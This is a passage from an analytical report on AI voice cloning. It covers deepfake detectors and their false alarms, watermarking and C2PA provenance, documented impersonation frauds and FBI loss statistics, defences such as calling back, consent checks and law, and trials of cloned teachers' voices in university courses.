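cost = 1.9 × share of real recordings rejected + share of fakes accepted

If a detector rejects 5 per cent of real recordings and accepts 8 per cent of fakes, its weighted error score is 1.9 × 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.175. Accepting everything gives a score of 1. Systems generally did worse on compressed speech with 8,000 samples a second, as on a traditional phone line, than with 16,000. They did worst on speech that had passed through a neural codec. Among the better half of the systems allowed to use pretrained networks, the median score was 0.26 for this speech and below 0.2 in the other conditions.

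A neural codec rebuilds speech with a decoder network, much as a voice generator does, so a real recording passed through one can carry similar traces. Wang and colleagues note that some noise-removal software may have the same effect. If calls and meetings come to use such software routinely, evidence that a network produced the sound will no longer show that the words are fake.

In Chandra and colleagues' tests, fine-tuned audio detectors were about 7 per cent less accurate on languages other than English and 18 per cent less accurate when music played in the background.

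### False alarms when fakes are rare

When fakes are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false, as with human listeners. Suppose a company checks 100,000 voice messages, 100 of them fake. The table uses the best commercial result above and one leading ASVspoof 5 system's results on two collections, with each detector set to the threshold that gives its EER.

| Detector | EER | Fakes caught, out of 100 | Real messages flagged | Alarms that are right | Alarms that are right if 5% of messages are fake |
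|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best commercial detector on ASVspoof 5 | 0.38% | almost 100 | 380 | 21% | 93% |
| Leading system on ASVspoof 5 | 3.30% | 97 | 3,297 | 2.8% | 61% |
| The same system on In-the-Wild | 13.37% | 87 | 13,357 | 0.6% | 25% |

Even with an error rate of 0.38 per cent, about four out of five alarms are false. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more fakes.

An alarm is still evidence that a message is fake. At an EER of 3.30 per cent, the detector flags 96.7 per cent of fakes and 3.3 per cent of real messages, so a fake is about 29 times as likely to set off the alarm. If 1 in 1,000 messages is fake, an alarm raises the chance that a particular message is fake to about 1 in 35. If investigators check only recordings that already look suspicious, and half of those are fake, about 97 per cent of alarms are right. On unfamiliar recordings like those in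 the last row, the figure would be 87 per cent.

### Watermarks

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced AudioSeal, a watermark for speech from the company Meta. One network takes in the speech and produces a faint signal of the same length, which the program adds to it:

marked speech = original speech + faint signal

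A second network receives a recording and estimates, for every sample, the probability that it carries the mark. The two networks train together, with a loss that penalises audible marks and mistakes in detecting them. The penalty for audible marks accounts for how loud sounds hide quieter ones at nearby frequencies. During training, the program also filters, resamples and otherwise edits the marked speech before the detector receives it, so the first network learns to make marks that survive such changes.

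To train the detector to find where a mark starts and stops, the program also replaces parts of the marked speech with unmarked sound. If someone inserts a marked, cloned "not" lasting 0.3 seconds into a real hour-long lecture, the detector can locate that word instead of giving a single result for the whole recording. The mark can also carry a 16-bit message, enough for 65,536 labels, so a company could record which version of its model made the speech.

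False alarms are much rarer than with an ordinary detector because the software searches for one known signal. Watermarks of this kind generally survive volume changes, resampling and common compression, but are less reliable after heavy processing or changes that the training didn't cover. Finding no mark proves little, because the speech may be real, its mark may have become unreadable, or it may come from a generator that uses another company's watermark or none. AudioSeal can mark any speech, so finding its mark shows that the recording went through the marking program, but indicates synthetic speech only if the operator marks nothing else.

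A company that generates speech on its own servers can mark everything it produces. If it releases the model for others to run, they can skip the marking, which is usually a separate step after generation. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues address this in *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (2024) by marking the training data, so that the model learns to produce marked sound by itself. Even after the model was trained further, their software recognised more than 75 per cent of its output, with one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked recordings. The method does not help detect the output of open models already released without a mark.

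### Signed provenance records

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera can create a record when it captures a video, and an editing program or speech generator can create one when it exports a file.

The software calculates a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the content. It puts the hash in a record with statements about the file, such as which device or program made it, what edits followed and whether AI generated any of it. It signs the record with a secret key. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. A certificate from a recognised authority identifies the key's owner, which is often the maker of the camera or program rather than the person using it.

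RSA is one of the signature methods that C2PA allows. In a simplified example, suppose the number calculated from the recording is 5. The signer raises it to a secret power, 7, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 14 to the public power, 3, which gives 2,744, and dividing by 33, which leaves the original 5. If someone changes a word in the recording, its number becomes, say, 8, and the signature no longer matches. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can feasibly work out the secret power from the public one.

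Legitimate edits add to the record. If the university trims ten minutes from a signed lecture, its editing program can create a new record that lists the cut and includes the camera's original record. A viewer can then trace the file back to the camera if every program along the way supports the standard.

The record often disappears when someone uploads the file. Many platforms compress videos again and discard attached data, and even if they kept the signature, it wouldn't match the compressed copy. The video then looks like any other unsigned video, so a missing record is not a sign that a video is fake.

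As a partial remedy, C2PA allows software to use a watermark or a fingerprint to find a copy of the record stored online. A fingerprint is a short description of the content that stays nearly the same after compression. Because the match is only approximate, it can identify the signed original but can't show that every word in the recording being checked is the same. Someone has to compare the two recordings to confirm that.

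A valid signature also doesn't show that the content is true. If the lecturer misreports a result in front of a signing camera, the video still gets a valid record. The signer supplies the statements in the record, so a note that no AI was involved is only as reliable as the person or program that wrote it.

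## How cloned voices and faces are used to impersonate people

The lecturer's ten-second welcome message is enough to clone a voice for a phone call as well as for a lesson. An impostor on a call can also hang up before anyone asks a question.

### The main forms

In a false family emergency, a caller claims that a relative has been jailed, hospitalized or kidnapped and needs money at once. The cloned voice may speak for only a few seconds before someone else takes over. In a slower version aimed at companies, a supposed executive asks an employee to make a confidential payment. The request often starts with an email or text message, and the scammer later uses the cloned voice to confirm it.

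Live voice and face conversion lets an impostor hold a conversation. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a video call to Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, from someone posing as the Ukrainian diplomat Dmytro Kuleba. The face and voice seemed right, and suspicion arose only when the caller asked politically charged questions about US elections. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, usually to get into the company's network. Sometimes the applicant's lips don't match the words, or a cough is audible but not visible.

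Scammers can fake an endorsement with an ordinary generated video because they don't need it to respond to anyone live. Scammers used tools from HeyGen and ElevenLabs to make several women who post videos online appear to promote products they had no connection to. Fraudulent investment clubs use similar fake videos of celebrities and chief executives.

Political fakes work in much the same way. Before Argentina's presidential election, altered audio made the footballer Lionel Messi seem to endorse Javier Milei. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. That voice was certainly a clone, because the political consultant Steve Kramer admitted ordering it.

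Some banks and apps use speaker-verification networks to let customers identify themselves by voice. Developers use the same kind of network to score cloning systems, so better cloning tends to weaken voice login. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments in which synthetic speech got past the voice checks of WeChat and Amazon's Alexa. A bank can add a detector for synthetic speech, but it still needs another proof of identity because the detector will miss some fakes.

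### The V.O.I.C.E. taxonomy

Fraud is only part of the harm. Sharma and colleagues sorted the risks of synthetic voices into 82 types under six headings:

| Heading | An example from their material |
|---|---|
| Privacy, safety and data protection | Trolls cloned actors' voices and posted videos containing personal details such as home addresses |
| Authentication, cybersecurity and espionage | The call to Senator Cardin |
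| Information integrity | YouTube channels published invented news in the voice of the Indian journalist Ravish Kumar |
| Individual rights, labour and commerce | An actor reported that a game company cloned her voice instead of paying her to re-record lines |
| Platform governance | A marketplace sold audio from a free voice generator without crediting the source |
| Psychological and social harm | A fan video made the actor Erica Lindbeck's voice sing without her consent, and the harassment that followed drove her off Twitter |

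The researchers built the taxonomy from three sets of data. They searched four databases, including those of the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and kept 569 incidents that involved generated voices. They also collected 2,221 Reddit posts and comments from September and October 2025, and gathered 1,067 reports from 187 people in the United States.

Of those 187 people, 96 were voice actors, and the researchers reached many of them through a professional association. That probably explains why the taxonomy covers disputes over work and pay so thoroughly. Participants could also report incidents they only suspected, and some described things they feared would happen, including a YouTuber who expected to be cloned but said it hadn't happened yet. The taxonomy is therefore useful as a list of what can go wrong, but the number of reports under a heading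 is weak evidence of how common or serious that harm is, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

### Three cases and the evidence for a clone

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying and apologising. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. He finally sent her to a grocery store to collect her daughter. When her daughter wasn't there, Del Mastro rang her and found she had been at work the whole time.

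The evidence for a clone is that Del Mastro recognised the voice, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Fake kidnappings are older than voice cloning, and an accomplice sobbing on the phone can convince a terrified parent, because crying distorts a voice and the parent has just been told whose voice to expect. A clone is quite possible here, but despite the headline, nobody has shown that the caller used one.

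The second case involves far more money. In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the group's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a transaction abroad. A caller, apparently a senior partner at a well-known law firm, then confirmed the instruction. The chairman told his finance department to make several transfers, mainly to China and Hong Kong. The fraudsters took €95 million, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). The bank soon noticed irregularities and alerted the authorities, who recovered roughly €53 million. About €36 million is still missing.

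Two unnamed people familiar with the matter gave Reuters these details, including the claim that the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. One of the two people said Milan prosecutors are investigating a suspect for computer fraud, so the theft is better supported than the voice cloning. Reuters also mentions a similar fraud in 2025, when callers imitating an Italian minister persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad. He later got the money back.

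On 5 November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI. According to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the indictment alleges that the group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. The victims included hospital systems in Missouri and California, a bank in Rhode Island and a pet food company in Florida.

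The alleged method closely resembles the one used against Fideuram. An accounts employee received an email about a confidential deal, supposedly from the chief executive. The defendants followed up with a phone or video call, using AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive then referred the employee to a fake lawyer, who explained where to send the money. One defendant had a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call", so some of the impersonation was probably ordinary acting. The $129 million covers the whole scheme, and it is impossible to tell how much of it depended on a cloned voice.

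Prosecutors have formally accused three people of using AI to impersonate corporate executives. Police arrested the three in Europe, and they are awaiting extradition, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). The formal accusation is stronger evidence that AI was involved than a victim's impression or an anonymous source, but no court has tested it yet.

Forensic evidence is rarer, because a phone call usually leaves no recording to test. Investigators could examine a fake from a high school near Baltimore because it was a file that thousands of people had shared. The recording, from early 2024, seemed to capture the principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. An analyst working with the FBI found traces of AI-generated content, with background noise added afterwards. Police arrested the school's athletic director, who in 2025, without admitting guilt,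 accepted a conviction for disrupting the school.

### What the official figures count

The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These are often quoted as figures for deepfakes, but they cover AI of any kind, including chatbots that write messages to victims. The FBI's breakdown gives a better idea of what voice cloning might account for:

| Type of fraud | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | All reported losses | AI share |
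|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise, including fake executives | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |

The closest figure for voice cloning alone is for "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these, about 0.6 per cent of the $893 million lost across all uses of AI. Some of the losses to fake executives and fake endorsements must also involve cloned voices, but the FBI doesn't separate them. Older people lost $352 million of the $893 million, according to AARP, an American organisation for people over 50.

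The true losses are probably much higher, because many victims never complain to the FBI. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the FBI's total for all internet crime that year as nearly $21 billion. In the survey, 12 per cent of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. If each victim suffered one scam, that would make 1.8 million such scams, about 80 times the number of complaints to the FBI that mention AI. The survey relies on people's memories and their guesses about whether AI was involved, so this is only a rough guide to the gap.

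The $129 million case also suggests that companies under-report. The alleged sum is more than four times what all American businesses told the FBI they lost to AI-related email fraud in 2025. Some of the thefts happened outside that year and some victims were abroad, but those differences would have to be very large to explain the gap.

Victims can also fail to notice AI or blame it wrongly. Someone who wires money after hearing a convincing clone may never learn that the voice was cloned. Victims of a human impersonator may blame AI afterwards, partly because news stories have made it the expected explanation and partly because it is less embarrassing. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 false emergency calls, 100 use a clone. If victims recognise AI in 60 of those and also blame it for 90 of the other 900, 150 complaints will mention cloning. That is 50% more than the true number, even though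 40 real clones are missing from the count.

The FBI is too confident that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. It treats total investment losses of more than $8 billion as proof, but investment fraud was widespread before generative AI, and much of the difference between that total and the losses reported as involving AI may be fraud that didn't use it.

Security companies publish much more dramatic numbers, often a percentage increase in deepfake attacks, but these are weak evidence. A percentage increase doesn't show how common the attacks are, since a rise from two cases to 20 is an increase of 900 per cent. Each company counts attacks on its own customers, so its count rises when it gains customers or makes its detector more sensitive. These companies also sell protection against the attacks they count. Official statistics can't yet be used to calculate a growth rate,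 because the FBI first counted losses to AI-related fraud in its 2025 report.

The security firm McAfee reported that three seconds of speech produced a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker, but a similarity score doesn't measure how many listeners the clone would fool.

### Calling back and code words

Because voices can be cloned, people who answer a call need another way to confirm who is speaking. In November 2026 the FTC warned that scammers can clone a relative's voice or appearance. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, advises anyone who gets an unexpected request for money or a security code to stop and check it through a phone number or app they already trust. Calling a trusted number works however good the clone is, because the check doesn't depend on recognizing the voice. The number shown on an incoming call isn't reliable, since callers can fake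 it.

Del Mastro's ordeal ended as soon as she phoned her daughter. The caller had stopped her from doing so for five hours by ordering her not to speak and keeping her moving. A second person with another phone could have made that call, which is presumably why he asked whether anyone was with her.

In the company frauds, the fraudsters also supplied the second confirmation that the victims received. The lawyer who rang Fideuram's chairman was part of the plot, as were the lawyers in the American indictment. In 2024 a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup suspected that a message was phishing, then joined a video call where everyone else was a fake who looked and sounded like a colleague. The company lost about $25.6 million. Seeing several familiar faces on a call doesn't make it more trustworthy if the fraudster sent the link. A company can guard against this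 by requiring the finance department to ring the executive on the number in its own directory before any large or unusual payment, even if the request is described as secret or urgent.

Families can also agree on a code word. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, recommends this to Arshad because people tend to lower their defences when a voice has a timbre like that of someone they know. It has to be something a stranger couldn't find online, so a pet's name is a poor choice. A code word is quicker than calling back and works even if the relative's phone is off. But a frightened parent may forget to ask for it, and a caller can claim that the relative is too hurt to answer, so calling back is better when possible.

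Acting quickly matters once the money has been sent, because banks can sometimes freeze the transfer. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team asked banks to freeze transfers in 3,900 cases, not only those involving AI, and stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58 per cent.

### Consent checks

Companies that offer voice cloning online can try to check that the speaker consents. For example, a service can ask for a recording of the speaker reading a randomly chosen sentence, then compare the voice with the reference recording. Someone who has only a clip taken from social media can't easily supply that recording.

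Many voice-cloning services have asked for little proof that users have the right to clone a voice. In March 2025, the testing organisation Consumer Reports assessed six cloning products. Four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio once they ticked a box saying they had the legal right to do so. Descript and Resemble AI had taken steps to make this harder. The services may have changed their rules since then.

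Open models can't enforce consent. According to its page, IndexTeam's *IndexTTS-2.5*, the open release of the model described earlier, does not verify that the speaker agreed and leaves this to the user. Even if the developers added a check, anyone running the model on their own computer could remove it. Open models also weaken the checks at hosted services, because a user could generate the random sentence with a clone from an open model and so get permission to make another. Still, a hosted service's check stops casual misuse and gives the company a record of who made a voice, which can help investigators.

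### Labelling, calls and likeness in law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers of generators must also mark synthetic sound and video in a form that software can detect, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the material is artificial. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a later deadline for marking the output of generators already on the market, but not for disclosing deepfakes.

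Labels that mark a recording as synthetic do little against fraud, because criminals won't label their own fakes. They are more useful for advertisements, dubbed films and other material made by people who intend to obey the law. The EU's data protection law also offers some protection, because it treats a voiceprint used to identify someone as biometric data. Sharma and colleagues argue that copying a person's voice without consent can violate that person's rights under the law, although the law never mentions digital replicas.

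In February 2024, a few weeks after the fake Biden calls, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent before using one in an automated call. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, rather than for using an AI-generated voice. In 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. The REAL Political Advertisements Act, a bill in Congress, would require political advertisements to disclose AI-generated audio.

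The main federal proposal on likeness is the NO FAKES Act. It would define a digital replica, let people hold companies and platforms liable for making or hosting one without consent, and create a way to get it removed. It was still a bill when Sharma and colleagues reviewed it in early 2026. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. That law covers pictures and video but not a voice alone.

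In the United States, legal protection for voices comes mostly from state law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives people rights over their voice, including imitations of it. In New York, the voice actors Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, alleging that the company had obtained recordings under false pretenses and sold clones of their voices. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed their trademark claims but allowed claims under New York's civil rights and consumer protection laws to proceed.

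Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and victims can only sue someone they can find. Sharma and colleagues observe that celebrities can use lawyers to fight a fake, while lesser-known actors and members of the public have to rely on platforms' complaint forms. They propose that cloning services pay part of their income from voices into a fund that would help victims and respond quickly to new fakes.

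## Cloned teachers and the authenticity of recorded lessons

Some universities now clone their own teachers, with the teachers' agreement. In 2025 the course platform edX introduced a course presented by "DAI-vid", an avatar that looks and sounds like David Joyner of Georgia Tech (Fortune, 2025). University of Miami's *A new kind of teaching assistant joins the AI classroom* (2026) describes an avatar of the computer scientist Geoff Sutcliffe that students can use at any hour. Harvard Business School uses clones of seven teachers in a $699 online course, where company founders practise sales calls and investor pitches. By August 2026, 760 founders had taken part, according to a Fortune story reprinted in ISPR's *Harvard among universities using AI clones of professors* (2026).

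Nobody is impersonating these teachers. Even so, a video of a teacher saying something is no longer good evidence that the teacher said it.

### What a recorded lesson used to show

A student watching a recorded lesson could once assume that the teacher had written, spoken and approved the words, and had been in front of the camera at the time. Authorship was always the least certain of these, since a teacher can read out a colleague's script. Speaking the words usually implied approving them, because a teacher could refuse to read a script they disagreed with, but a clone removes that chance to refuse.

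| Lesson | Did the teacher write it? | Speak it? | Approve it? | Was the teacher present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recording | Usually | Yes | Usually | Yes, during recording |
| One sentence corrected with a clone | Usually | All but that sentence | Only if the teacher checked the change | All but that sentence |
| Translation in a cloned voice | Only the original | No | Only if someone checked the translation for the teacher | Only for the original |
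| Generated script with a cloned voice and face | No | No | Only if the teacher checked it | No |
| New lesson made after the teacher has left | Perhaps in part | No | Only if the teacher still reviews it | No |

Correcting a sentence seems the most harmless of these uses. *How to use AI voice cloning to accelerate online course design* (Times Higher Education, 2026), by two Georgia Tech course producers, describes using a cloned voice to replace mistakes and outdated statements without another studio session. The lecturer still needs to check every new sentence, even short ones, because a single inserted "not" can reverse a lecture's conclusion.

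Translation is harder to approve because the lecturer may not speak the language. Martin Ebner and Sandra Schön of Graz University of Technology used avatars of themselves to teach online courses in several languages. In an article for the European University Association, they report that colleagues and students asked how they had learned such fluent Spanish or Portuguese. These viewers wrongly concluded that the two spoke the languages, even though nobody had misrepresented the lesson. A fluent voice can also deliver a wrong translation, so someone who speaks the language has to compare it with the original.

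When a lesson covers settled facts, a lecturer can make up for not having written a generated script by checking it carefully. Checking works less well when students want the lecturer's own judgement, for example on which of two explanations of a famine is more convincing, because a lecturer can approve a reasonable paragraph without having reached its conclusion independently.

Ebner and Schön also ask whether an avatar could go on teaching after the lecturer leaves the university, retires or dies. Replaying an old lesson raises fewer problems than making a new one, because even a lecturer who agreed in advance to the use of their voice can't have approved sentences that nobody had written yet. If the university updates a lesson on drug doses after the lecturer's death, another expert has to approve it, and students should know that expert's name.

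### A trial of a cloned voice in Lyon

The best direct test of a cloned teacher's voice is a trial at the University of Lyon's medical school in France, reported in *Voice Cloning Using AI vs Traditional Audio Recording for Prerecorded Courses* (Gavoille, 2026). It used four lectures of about ten minutes each on how to assess medical research. One group of students heard the teacher's own recording, made with a lapel microphone and basic editing, and the other heard a clone made with ElevenLabs software. The slides and scripts were the same, and nobody told the students that the trial was about the sound.

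The researchers randomised 88 students and included the 64 who watched at least 15 seconds of a video. Fifty of them took at least one of two multiple-choice tests, which opened a month after the lectures.

| | Cloned voice | Teacher's recording |
|---|---|---|
| Students randomised | 44 | 44 |
| Students included | 34 | 30 |
| Students with a test score | 25 | 25 |
| Total score, out of 100 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
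| Score for knowledge of the lectures | 54.3 | 52.6 |
| Score for applying it to a research article | 47.0 | 51.5 |
| Did not find the voice pleasant | 11% | 1% |
| Teacher's time per video | 22.5 minutes | 35 minutes |

None of the differences in scores or opinions was statistically significant. That doesn't prove that people learn equally well from the two voices, as the researchers acknowledge.

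The trial could easily have missed a modest difference. The researchers had planned for 90 students and a standard deviation of 15 points, which would have let them detect a difference of ten. They ended up with 50 scores, but these varied much less than expected, with a standard deviation of 6. For two groups of 25, the smallest difference that such a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is roughly:

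2.8 × 6 × √(2 ÷ 25) = 4.8 points

A true difference of three points, or half a standard deviation, would probably have gone unnoticed.

The main result also contains an error. Gavoille gives the difference in total score, adjusted for year of study, as −0.9 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 4.4. In this kind of analysis the estimate lies in the middle of the interval, but the middle here is about +0.9. Either the estimate has the wrong sign or the interval should run from −4.4 to 2.7. The published figures therefore don't show which group did slightly better after the adjustment, though both versions of the interval exclude a difference of ten points. The application test result has a similar error, since its estimate is −4.9 but its interval, from −7.7 to 0.4, is centred on about −3.7.

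The scores may be a bigger problem. Each question had five items, with a point for every correct answer. If students had to mark each item true or false, guessing alone would give about 50 out of 100. The paper doesn't describe the marking in enough detail to tell whether they did. If most students were guessing, the test would hide a difference between the voices. The students also took no test beforehand, so the trial can't show how much either group learned.

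The saving in time is clearer, though it was measured with one teacher, who was also one of the researchers. The clone saved 12.5 minutes per video, or 36 per cent. It needed 30 minutes of training speech, and recording that speech doesn't appear among the tasks the researchers timed. If the recording took half an hour, the clone saved time overall from the third video onward. The Georgia Tech producers report saving over 60 per cent of production and editing time compared with studio methods, but don't explain how they measured it.

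The trial used professional cloning, so its results may not apply to an instant clone, which might capture less of the teacher's rhythm and emphasis.

### What other trials replaced

Most other experiments changed several things at once. *Comparing human-made and AI-generated teaching videos* (Netland, von Dzengelevski and colleagues, 2025) tested short videos on four management topics. ChatGPT wrote the AI versions' scripts, and HeyGen's software, then called Movio, animated one photograph of each teacher. Each of the 447 participants watched two AI videos and two human-made ones.

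Participants rated the human-made videos slightly higher, at 4.17 out of 5 against 4.03. They preferred the AI version for two topics and the human version, more strongly, for the other two. Differences in script quality could explain this as easily as the face or voice. Exam scores were almost identical, at 1.24 correct answers out of three for topics taught by a human-made video and 1.23 for the others. Guessing would give 0.75, so the participants, who were paid workers recruited online, may not have learned enough for a difference to appear.

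The AI videos took three or four hours each to make, compared with about 16 to 28 hours for the human-made ones, mostly for production. Part of the time saved came from generating illustrations instead of searching for them, which a teacher could do without cloning anything.

*From recorded to AI-generated instructional videos* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 76 students in China watched either a recorded or a generated lesson on eight unfamiliar English words. Those who saw the generated version remembered 7.50 of the meanings on average, against 6.53 for the recorded version. They did not do significantly better at using the words in new sentences or choosing synonyms. The test followed immediately, so it doesn't show what they remembered later. The researchers suggest that the generated lesson's standard accent and more orderly script helped, but neither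 requires a clone. Students felt less social presence, the sense of being with another person, in the generated lesson, rating it 2.89 out of 5 against 3.66 for the recorded one.

Albrecht (2026), in *Learning Gain and User Experience of AI Avatar–Based and Human-Presented Explainer Videos*, used the same script for the avatar and the human presenter but tested only 13 engineering students. Students who first watched an avatar explain fuel cells gave a median of 5 newly correct answers out of 7, compared with 4.5 for those who first watched a person. The avatar group knew less at the start, so it had more to gain. All the students then watched the other version, and they rated the human presenter higher on all four scales of a standard questionnaire.

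*Exploring the Acceptance of AI Video Technology in Distance Learning Environments* comes closer to the case of a cloned lecturer. It reports interviews with five students who took one online module from their instructor and another from an avatar that copied the instructor's appearance and voice. The students generally found the human more engaging and the avatar detached, and some felt uncomfortable because the avatar looked nearly human. They still saw some value in using it to make courses more widely available. The interviews identify reactions worth studying, but five are too few to show how common those reactions are.

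| Study | Voice | Face | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavoille | Cloned from 30 minutes of speech | None | The same in both versions |
| Netland and colleagues | Synthetic, not described as a clone | Animated from the teacher's photograph | Written by ChatGPT |
| Xu and colleagues | Stock synthetic voice | Animated from video of the teacher | Written by a version of ChatGPT |
| Albrecht | Synthetic, not a clone | Stock avatar | The same in both versions |
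| *Exploring the Acceptance of AI Video Technology in Distance Learning Environments* | Imitated the instructor's | Imitated the instructor's | Not described |

Only the Lyon trial replaced the voice and nothing else. Two other studies animated a real teacher's face, but it is unclear whether they also cloned the teacher's voice. Their students saw a real, possibly familiar person but may have heard a stranger's voice.

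A trial outside universities suggests that the teacher's voice isn't always the best one to clone. *Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Patient Health Education Using Voice Cloning and ChatGPT* compared patients who heard health advice in a clone of a doctor's voice with patients who heard it in a clone of their own. Those who heard their own voice retained more and followed their treatment better. The researchers think that people pay more attention to information connected with themselves. Both groups heard clones, so the trial doesn't show whether cloned speech works better than a recording.

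### A clone that answers questions

Teachers can at least read a scripted lesson before students hear it, but they can't do this with the answers generated by the system in *Generative Lecture* (Jo, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A student watching a lecture selects part of a slide and types a question. The video pauses while the program sends the question, the selected area and summaries of the slide and lecture to a language model. An avatar of the instructor then speaks the answer as the text appears in an empty part of the slide, and the lecture resumes.

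To make the avatar, the researchers cloned a face from two minutes of video and a voice from 30 seconds of audio. They used lectures from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but had another speaker re-record them to avoid copying the original lecturers' likenesses.

Twelve students each studied one lecture with this system and one with an ordinary player that included quizzes and let them search the web or ask ChatGPT. Their scores rose by 48.3 points out of 100 with the new system and by 50.8 with the ordinary one. The test statistics imply a 95 per cent interval from about 21 points worse with the new system to 16 points better, which is too wide to show whether students learned more with either. Students were more satisfied with the new system and much less frustrated, rating their frustration at 2.08 compared with 5.00. But it also had features such as automatic highlighting, which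 every participant found helpful, so these ratings can't be attributed to the clone alone.

One student liked having the avatar there to answer questions. Another worried that it might make students feel closer to the instructor at first but more distant later, because it isn't the instructor. Participants also felt that small mistakes were more serious coming from a figure who looked like a teacher. One student mistakenly objected to an analogy that put ten people on a basketball court, which is the correct number for two teams of five.

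Five university instructors also tried the system. Four thought a visible face made it more engaging, but three were uncomfortable with such a realistic avatar. One feared it might say "something I don't believe in", and another did not want the instructor's face to make students trust an answer completely.

Their concern is reasonable. The instructor spoke the words in the original lecture and could stand by them, but the answer uses the same face and voice to deliver words the instructor did not write, approve or even know about. Students move between the lecture and the answers in the same window, so a label at the start of the course is not enough. The instructors suggested tagging the avatar or making it a cartoon. *Talking Slide Avatars* (2026) similarly favours a modestly stylised avatar in many cases, partly because a nearly convincing face can distract viewers.

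### The case for cloning a teacher

Cloning can bring a teacher to students who would otherwise have no access to one. Harvard aims its course at people who may never study there, and the Miami avatar is available when Sutcliffe is asleep. *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (Gazis, Chamalidou and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on massive open online courses. It notes that most are in English and argues that translated speech could make them fairer to people who speak other languages. Clearer speech may also help students with hearing difficulties.

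Most of these benefits require synthetic speech but not a cloned voice. *Transforming Higher Education with AI-Powered Video Lectures* (Zhang, 2025) reports a pilot in two courses where videos narrated by Amazon's stock voices led to learning outcomes comparable to those from human-made videos. With a stock narrator, Ebner and Schön could also offer a course in Portuguese without being complimented on their Portuguese.

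A clone is more useful when a change of voice would distract students, as with one corrected sentence in the middle of a lecture. It may also help students feel that one person is guiding them through a course, although the trials above don't show that it improves learning.

The case for cloning a teacher's voice is strongest when the teacher has lost it through illness. Old lectures could supply the reference recording. The teacher could write and approve every word, and the clone would replace only the speaking. An ordinary safeguard that asks the speaker to read a random sentence aloud would exclude this teacher, so the service needs another way to confirm identity.

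Students may accept a clone as an addition but not as a replacement. Students at George Mason University told Sanja Avramovic, a health technology professor, that the avatars in her classes were monotone and robotic, according to The College Fix. They preferred her own teaching but did not want her to drop the avatars entirely.

### False lessons and doubts about real ones

A teacher with many hours of lectures online is easy to copy. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, spent months trying to get YouTube to remove hundreds of fake videos of him. His office found 43 channels that carried them, according to an AFP report published by eNCA (2026). The fakes also appeared on TikTok (OECD, *US Academic Targeted by AI-Generated Deepfake Videos*, 2026). Maldita.es' *A network of 15 YouTube channels with over 200 deepfakes* (2026) identified more than 200 apparent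 fakes in Spanish alone, and only some of the channels labelled their videos as altered or synthetic.

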